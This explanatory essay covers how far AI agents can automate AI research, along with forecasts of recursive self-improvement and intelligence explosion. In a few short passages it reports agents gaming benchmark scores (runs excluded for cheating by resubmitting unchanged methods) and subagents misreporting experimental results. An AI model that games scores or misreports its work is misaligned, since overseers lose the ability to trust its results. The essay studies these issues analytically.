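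The agents did all the engineering. They repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. People patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but didn't help with the experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

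OpenAI's records of its staff's work are less favorable to the models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had by September built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people choose the tasks and can help a great deal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

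In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

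Success rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives rates for broader categories, with 58% for analysis and 43% for infrastructure.

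So some of the lowest rates are for programming, the work models are supposed to be best at. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could write new code that only had to work for their own experiments. Code for running OpenAI's models has to fit into a large existing system and be very fast, which probably explains much of the difference. Even so, in an internal poll reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

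OpenAI's figures are compatible with Ramez Naam's finding, mentioned earlier, that the 80% time horizon on the company's own work grew slowly between June and October, even though the two seem to conflict. Fitting METR's curve roughly to OpenAI's two success rates, with the tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50% time horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve becomes flatter. These 80% figures are shaky, since they describe tasks much shorter than those used to measure the success rates.

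Naam's reading matters more to a researcher who can't check everything an agent does. Even the 2.2-hour figure supports his broader point, because it is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured on its own tasks for a model available that spring.

### Designing experiments when the goal has a score

Models have done best at designing experiments when people have already chosen the question and a way to score the answer. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to perform nearly as well as it would with correct labels. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers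 half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and created the scoring. The agents also worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the researchers, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

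*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried this approach on ten common faults in AI models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to raise a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

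Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers submitted each idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing a score. The scoring also made it hard to do well on a first attempt, because a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

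Luck also inflates the agents' result because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If random error typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points too high.

Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Surprisingly, the runs with a human idea did no better. Agents may therefore need little human direction on this kind of problem, though agents in both groups had read the same human research before they began.

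A score makes up for an agent's mediocre research judgment, much as good tests make up for its coding mistakes. The agent can try many ideas and keep whichever one scores best, and a bad idea uses only half an hour on one chip. Whoever created the score has also already done some of the hardest research by deciding which fault matters and what would count as fixing it. Agents still sometimes try to raise the score without improving their method. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result.

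### Interpreting results and deciding what to do next

Kirgis and colleagues used the same model as Chen and colleagues, but their agents had no score to improve, and the results were much worse. On a scale of 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong when the experiments gave disappointing results.

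The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when the tests failed. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals that failed to reveal that the data had changed, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

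The agents had AI reviewers examine their drafts, but the criticism didn't help much. The reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That model failed in much the same way, except that it spent the whole budget in just over two days.

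Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their interpretation. They also don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, these failures matter less for the speed of AI progress.

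Anthropic ran a narrower test of how well models choose next steps. It found 129 moments in real Claude sessions from early 2026 when a researcher investigating a problem such as a crashing training run had pursued an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, released about five months later, won 64%.

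In each of these moments the researcher had chosen badly, so the results make the models look better than they would in ordinary work. Anthropic also tested 127 moments in which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of them. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were bad. The judge also knew that the researcher's bad choices had gone wrong, but never saw how the models' suggestions would have turned out. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

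*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated AI safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. A company might then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. Scored problems carry less of this risk because a test can expose a bad method. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. An agent can check what happened in an experiment against the records, but it is harder to check whether the experiment answered the right question.

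### Choosing the question

OpenAI's September data suggest that models do less in high-level planning than in any other part of AI research. The company sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Agents did more of many kinds of technical work than at the start of the year, but they still rarely did high-level planning.

For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with every idea they named, although AI had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who work on initial training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his but worked well only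 after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These are a few people's recollections, and in a long conversation it is often hard to tell who had an idea first.

Measuring a model's research taste directly is difficult because it can take years to learn whether a question was good, and nobody learns what the rejected questions would have led to. TastyBench, an early attempt, uses citations as a substitute. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, kept the 38 that proposed suitable new methods, and ranked them by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. It then gave models short descriptions of the ideas, two at a time, and asked them to choose the more promising one.

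Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, and longer descriptions barely helped. Gemini did better when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, but its ranking still had a correlation of only 0.525 with the real one. TastyBench concludes that these models did not have superhuman taste. It does not conclude that their taste was worse than people's, because no people took the test, and they might have done just as badly. It also considers citations a flawed measure. The models are now about a year old.

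A paper can be cited often because its authors are famous or its topic suddenly became fashionable, while an idea that cuts the cost of training by a third gets no citations if one company keeps it secret. TastyBench also included only papers that already had at least 20 citations. This excluded most unsuccessful ideas, and avoiding those is a large part of good research taste.

Experts' preferences aren't much better. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Experts have less information when they judge an untested idea instead of finished work, and they may favor ideas that resemble their own.

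A better test would compare predictions with results. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes outperformed human experts. This is evidence of research taste, but somebody had already supplied both ideas and chosen the benchmarks. To test how well models choose questions, a company could give a model and a research team equal computing power, let each choose its own experiments, and compare how much the results improved the next model. That would be expensive, and one lucky discovery could decide the outcome.

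### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the work across all of its AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works fully autonomously. Claude leads a task at AL4, which means it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it can do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, but none had reached AL5.

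A person can still choose the goal at AL4, so people might still be choosing every question even if Claude led all of Anthropic's research by this definition. Only AL5 requires the AI to find the problem and decide what to do about it, as well as to develop, test and deploy the solution.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at its 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and work records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI contribution. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, such as overlooking help that people gave in person and never wrote down.

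The steep rise since February also depends on where the lines between levels are set. Suppose Claude used to need frequent corrections on a quarter of the company's work and now needs only occasional ones. All of that work might move from AL3 to AL4 within a few months, even though Claude had improved only moderately. Anthropic's published totals don't show how much of the 26% is coding.

### Whether skill at implementation has predicted the rest

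Models that are better at implementing experiments have generally been better at the other parts of AI research too. Mythos Preview beat earlier Claude models both at speeding up training code and at choosing what to do next. As with benchmark scores that rise together, this doesn't show that better coding produced better judgment.

Models' skill at implementation has been a poor guide to their skill at the other steps. By summer 2026, Opus 4.8 could do all the engineering for a conference paper, but it could not tell that its experiments were too weak to support its conclusions. With a score to guide it, the same model found methods that beat experienced researchers' untested ideas. Its coding ability was the same in both cases. The results differed largely because people had already supplied more of the judgment in the second case, although the research topics and the agents' software also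 differed.

Models' judgment may still catch up. Anthropic suggests that research taste could be another ability that models lack at first and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead of models at generating ideas for long, according to Infobae. But in Ryan Greenblatt's experience, models' taste improved more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. The OpenAI researcher's colleagues also complained that agents still lacked taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely.

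Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 may be a poor test, because Anthropic has limited its abilities in advanced AI research. If the other models get much better reviews, research judgment will have improved within months of engineering skill. If they write better code but still get scores of 1 and 2, improvements in coding will have been a poor sign of progress in the rest of research.

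## Would automated AI research accelerate itself and produce general ability?

Even if AI models took over all of AI research, including the parts that require judgment they now lack, AGI would not follow automatically. Each improvement would have to speed up the next enough to offset improvements getting harder to find, and the gains would have to extend to work other than AI research. People disagree about whether either would happen. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research center CSET, notes that some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the early stages of the loop that Good described in the 1960s, while others see people using new tools.

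### The core feedback loop

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips. That model contributes more to research, which produces even better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. They measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

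A loop of this kind doesn't have to accelerate. Computer chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades, and chip research still needs more and more people to keep up the same rate of progress. What matters is how much of each gain survives a trip around the loop. Cunningham and colleagues express this as the product of three elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

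(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises 1%. It already allows for ideas becoming harder to find.
- Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The second term is the percentage by which it rises when models become 1% more capable.
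- The third term is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no people or chips. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Below 1, it slows down unless something outside the loop keeps growing.

### The 15% threshold

To quantify this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which lets them express the last two elasticities in terms of points on the index.

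They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's ECI, and a threefold gain adds about seven points. The product then exceeds 1 only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than that.

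The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said they were about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

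With 9%, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. If someone improves the algorithms by 1%, the resulting models add enough research effort to improve the algorithms by another 0.6%, then another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. So even a loop below the threshold can more than double the effect of outside effort, but the gains shrink each round, and progress still depends on the company adding researchers and chips.

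### How uncertain the inputs are

The conclusion can change if any of the three numbers is wrong. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold rises from 15% to 18% under the lower estimate. Under the higher estimate, it falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself.

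Research effort is uncertain too, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending goes to running AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means total research effort is now growing, say, fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises to about 23%.

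The effect of better algorithms on capability is the best measured of the three, but the estimate comes from data on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. There is evidence against this, because many algorithmic advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a company with a fixed number of chips could keep discovering better algorithms and get nothing from them until it bought more chips. However, researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because companies kept buying chips and wanted algorithms that suited their growing compute. An AI with a fixed supply of compute would have reason to look for improvements that work at that scale.

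The 9% is the weakest number. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability. The fourfold gain comes from people's opinions of their own productivity, which METR found unreliable in an experiment with software developers. The poll was about Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8. A gain in human productivity also overstates the gain in research effort, since research depends on experimental compute too.

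However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest gains may be larger. If the first eight points made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the next eight raised that to 4 times, the average would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last eight would be 14% per point, just below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger in roughly this way. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of little use to researchers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase also suggests that AI labor has become much more valuable in research. This matters for their alternative estimate of the second term, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a measure of how well more capable models substitute for more copies of a model. Older data put that measure between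 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would need to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. OpenAI's spending is moving in that direction, though its starting point is secret.

### Lasting acceleration or a series of jumps

Tom Cunningham, lead author on these estimates, has also worked on a theory in which AI's help with research fades quickly. Most theories treat AI as either making human researchers more effective or replacing them, and in both cases a better AI model makes research permanently faster. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, suggests that each new AI model instead produces a one-time jump. The AI model finds the improvements that are easy for it to reach, much as someone picks the low apples on a tree, and spending more on the same model then achieves very little.

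A METR experiment is consistent with this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but their returns diminished much less as spending grew. The agents' results come from a single run, and people had already worked hard on NanoGPT, so it may have less room for improvement than the rest of AI research.

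Repeated jumps could still add up to a lot of progress if new models arrived quickly and each could achieve much more than the one before. But a company couldn't set off runaway progress just by running more copies of one good model.

### What might happen after full automation

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson study a later stage, when AI can handle the entire process of AI development. They argue that progress would probably keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware, and that AI could become dramatically more advanced within months. They found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown.

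This result differs from that of Cunningham and colleagues mostly because the two analyses assume different amounts of automation. If AI does all the research, a 1% improvement in software efficiency lets a company run 1% more AI researchers on the same chips. The last two terms of the condition then multiply to 1, so any return to research above 1 satisfies the condition. Today, a 1% improvement adds only about 0.6% to research effort because people still do much of the work, so the return would have to be about 1.7.

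Whether progress would speed up or slow down after full automation depends on the return to research, r. Doubling the number of researchers eventually makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the analyst Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" when progress accelerates and "fizzle" when it slows down.

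In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r for three areas of AI research, including computer vision. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges extend below 1, where progress would fizzle. Ho and Whitfill don't think historical data can settle the matter.

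Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion is possible, meaning that AI could compress years of progress into months or less. Their September 2026 paper is notable because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues consider anything from 2 million to 200 million plausible. This assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

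They then average Ho and Whitfill's estimates and calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. The first nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which AI would be improving ten times as fast as today.

If the same pattern continued, any number of further doublings would take less than two more months in total. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula breaks down at such speeds. The formula also leaves out limits on compute and data. Chan and colleagues list other problems with the historical estimates of r. These may be too high because companies also bought far more chips in those years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from hardware. They may be too low because they mostly ignore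 improvements made after a model's initial training, and because they treat a better researcher as equivalent to more researchers, although a very large number of mediocre researchers might never match one brilliant one.

It would also be hard to put millions of AI researchers to work at once. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can produce twice as much. But Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Some work also has to wait for other work. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't interpret the result before it exists. Eth and Davidson think more efficient training would shorten such delays, and Chan and colleagues suggest improving one model repeatedly instead of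 training each successor from scratch. Neither group knows how much time these methods could save.

Chan and colleagues agree with Cunningham and colleagues that current productivity gains are below the threshold, and think newer models are probably approaching it. The evidence is strong enough to take an explosion seriously but much too weak to forecast one confidently, because every estimate of what happens after full automation relies on data from years when people did the research.

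### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even explosive progress in AI research might not produce AGI. The loop described so far has only one kind of capability, but Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capabilities from broad ones. In that version, better algorithms can raise both, but only the narrow ones feed back into research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster even if the models got no better at broad tasks such as running a hospital.

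Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each further improvement in algorithms adds to them. Suppose algorithmic efficiency follows the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculate, and the first doubling adds eight points to a measure of broad ability. Each later doubling might also add eight points, or it might add half as much as the one before because the models lack data on the remaining skills.

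| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes | Broad points gained per month if every doubling adds 8 | Broad points gained per month if the gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Second | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

In the last column, broad ability improves more and more slowly while AI research speeds up. Broad ability can never gain more than 16 points, no matter how quickly the doublings come.

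In practice, the division would be less clear-cut. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include algorithm design and many tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics. Its economic effects would be large but very uneven. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything.

A narrow acceleration could also spread to general ability. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while they work, which would help with nearly every job. But the same researchers think AI could be good at making measurable improvements to algorithms and poor at finding such breakthroughs.

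Their calibration can't show which is more likely, because it measures capability with the ECI. A loop strong enough to keep raising the ECI might or might not raise abilities that benchmarks miss.

### The "Goodhart Singularity"

*The Goodhart Singularity*, by Tom Reed, gives a reason to expect a large gap between narrow and broad ability. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but denies that millions of brilliant automated researchers, working in a data center with little contact with the rest of the economy, would soon learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. He thinks they would improve their successors' test scores and mistake this for progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

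Reed starts from the premise that models get good at what they practice. He argues that their skills would not be so uneven if they were acquiring a single general ability. A model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam without being able to practice law, and can still lose at tic-tac-toe. Reed also looks at what AI companies buy. Mechanize, the startup that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending about a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness. If practice on some tasks made models good at everything, companies would have little need to pay for such environments. Reed admits that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalizes, but says that if it generalized well, he would expect companies to have shown this by now.

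This premise has become less secure since he wrote in May 2026. The large gains on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games came within a few months, although OpenAI may have trained its model on similar games. The small experiments described earlier gave mixed results. Training on code helped little in law or medicine, but practice at long tasks in finance and shopping helped with software.

Reed argues that companies lack the data models would need to practice most skills. One of his examples is choosing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's army. Today's AI could help an engineer design a drone, but he doubts that even a much later model could do the whole job without hearing from soldiers or seeing its first prototypes crash.

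More efficient learning wouldn't solve this, in his view, because a model can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He is also unimpressed by algorithmic progress so far, since much of it seems to come from better data. But the first argument depends heavily on whether useful data is absent or merely scarce. If a skill normally takes a million examples to learn, a method that needs 10,000 times less data can learn it from 100 examples but not from zero. Most occupations have at least some data, such as case studies, court transcripts, memoirs or recorded meetings.

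Reed next argues that simulation can't supply the missing practice, because the AI researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation was accurate. He imagines a future Claude trying to make its successor better at becoming president of the United States. It could measure the successor only with a test it had invented. Even a good test can be far from the real standard, as when project maintainers rejected about half of the code that passed SWE-bench's tests.

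Reed's more speculative reason is that a simulator can't copy preferences people have yet to reveal, the point about markets mentioned earlier. He traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Reed compares the problem to playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he spends weeks planning a strategy that the other players make worthless within minutes.

Reed concludes that AI will learn most skills only if it is used throughout the economy or if companies recreate parts of the economy at great expense. An AI company could, for example, build factories and have workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He expects superintelligence to arrive through years of selling products, finding out what customers need and collecting data.

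### Replies to Reed

The human brain is good evidence that learning can require much less data than language models use. A trainee lawyer has read a tiny fraction of what a language model has, yet she learns to negotiate from a few dozen deals, most of which she only watches. Automated researchers would have good reason to look for a learning method this efficient, and they might not need data from every occupation to find it. They could leave a language, a game or a branch of mathematics out of a model's training data, then measure how many examples the model needs to learn it. A method that worked on hundreds of very different subjects would probably work on some that nobody had tested.

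Reed answers that evolution produced human learning by exposing our ancestors to a huge variety of real problems, and that researchers can't choose between learning methods without something similar. He may be right that hidden games and languages are too tidy. But that is a weaker claim than saying the data don't exist, and AI companies do have a large and varied collection of problems.

A related reply is based on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. An AI that learned as quickly as a talented new employee could learn an occupation on the job instead of mastering it inside the data center. Unlike with human employees, a company might also combine what a thousand copies learned in their first week and give it to all of them. On this view, AI needs contact with the world, as Reed argues, but the contact doesn't have to take long. The time needed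 would vary by job. A thousand copies could learn a great deal about customer complaints in a week, but they would still have to wait years to find out whether a drug or a factory was a good idea.

Skill at AI research may also transfer to other fields. AI researchers, biologists and market analysts all have to form hypotheses, design fair comparisons and notice when a result is too good to be true. An AI that learned these skills thoroughly might start in a new field like a competent scientist who lacks experience there, and know which information to collect first. So far, there is little evidence of such transfer, and today's models haven't mastered these skills even within AI research.

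One reader of Reed's essay questions whether generality has to grow gradually with data. In an effect called grokking, a model that seems only to have memorized its training examples suddenly begins to do well on new ones after much more training. If broad skills behaved like this, progress could look piecemeal until shortly before it became general. The reader admits that nobody knows where such a threshold would be. He also points out that companies will keep deploying AI in the easiest industries anyway, and can use what it learns there.

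That last point matters because Reed's argument is mainly about isolated research. The leading AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, and business customers give these companies' agents real work every day. That work could supply much of the feedback he says is missing, if customers agree to share it. An explosion that depended on customers would be slower and more visible than one inside a data center, but it could still happen within a few years.

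### Slow change in AI research, sudden change elsewhere

Daniel Paleka agrees with Reed that models mostly improve at what companies train them to do, but he expects other work to change suddenly. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), he divides the history of AI into three periods. At first, developers built or trained each system for a particular task. From about 2019 to 2023, training on more and more internet text made models better at almost everything, without developers targeting particular skills. Since then, developers have again chosen which skills to improve, using carefully selected data and training environments.

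Paleka expects reinforcement learning to generalize somewhat better in time. But he doubts that models will again improve so widely by accident, because the skills they still lack are more specialized and less related to one another.

Paleka predicts steady progress in automating AI research because companies are already trying as hard as they can, so there should be few easy gains left. As long as automating research keeps speeding research up, companies have little reason, except to make money, to divert their best people to improving models at teaching or fiction. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential in such fields. He expects the change for teachers and novelists to be abrupt because companies could turn to these fields once AI research is automated.

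Companies bought large training environments for law and finance in 2026, which suggests that they have not waited that long. This fits his exception for making money, but it could also make the later change less sudden, because some of the easy gains will already have been made.

If Paleka is right, slow progress outside coding is weak evidence that the rest of the economy is hard to automate, and a forecaster who extrapolated from it would badly underestimate later automation. Automating AI research would change surprisingly little if Reed is right.

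### The premise on which they disagree

Reed, Paleka, and Chan and colleagues could agree about the core feedback loop and still expect different futures, because they differ on whether automated researchers could get good enough feedback on other kinds of work without years of contact with the world. Reed thinks they couldn't. Paleka predicts rapid change, which requires that they could for most intellectual work. Chan and colleagues leave the question open. They say that the supply of useful data differs greatly between fields, that biology may depend on slow and costly experiments, and that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it does in general.

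Automated research could speed up progress on some skills more than others. Automated researchers could probably get good feedback on bookkeeping from old accounts, but almost none on running for president. A few large areas without good feedback would be enough to delay AGI, even if progress on everything that resembles programming had sped up enormously.

Both sides expect faster progress in coding, so it can't settle this disagreement. A better test would be to give successive models a job in a field their developers had not trained them for, such as running a small shop, and count the weeks of ordinary experience each needed to match a capable new manager. If that time fell quickly from one model to the next, Reed's obstacle would be disappearing. If each model wrote better code than the last but learned to run the shop no faster, the acceleration would be narrow.

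## Which kinds of knowledge work matter most for the speed of AI progress?

Writing code is only one of the jobs that go into a better AI model, and Mint describes several others. Data scientists work on theory, systems engineers make small experiments work at full scale, some staff look for new training data, and safety teams check the result. Outside the AI company, engineers design chips, builders put up data centers, and customers pay for a growing share of the work. We can compare these kinds of work by asking how much faster AI would improve if it took over one of them completely while the rest stayed the same.

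Nobody has measured which kinds of knowledge work matter most for the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's catalog of occupations, comes closest. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current models automate each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings don't measure how much progress depends on each task. Epoch AI doesn't know which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion, and some may become unnecessary. For example, AI systems doing the research might not need to write each other memos.

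### Why improving one component isn't enough

AI will probably become good at some parts of building a model well before others. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what could happen then. Suppose that making a model takes two processes, such as initial training and reinforcement learning, and that the total cost in computing power is the sum of the two. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes and A is the overall efficiency, then

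1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

When A1 = A2 = 1, each process needs one unit of computing power, for a total of two. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 1.1 units and overall efficiency rises to 1.82 times its old level (2/1.1). A hundredfold gain cuts the total to 1.01 units and raises overall efficiency to 1.98 times its old level. No gain in the second process can double overall efficiency, because the first process still needs a full unit.

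This is Amdahl's law applied to computing power instead of researchers' time. At first, the gains can look like the start of a lasting acceleration. If AI doubled A2 every six months, overall efficiency would rise by 33% in the first six months, then by 20%, 11%, 6% and 3% in the next four periods. Better models might double A2 sooner, but that wouldn't raise the limit, which is twice the original efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and it ends unless AI also improves the slow component, A1. If A1 doubled too, the limit would rise to four times the original efficiency.

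A spurt can also end because a process has little room for improvement. Kernels are small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already run at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, even perfect kernels would only be twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, so perfecting the kernels would give a company a one-time gain equal to about seven months of that growth.

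### Where past gains came from

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that growth in computing power had contributed more to improvements in language models over the previous decade than gains in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers often call these efficiency gains "algorithmic progress", which suggests that they come from clever ideas, but later work has cast doubt on whether they came mainly from algorithms.

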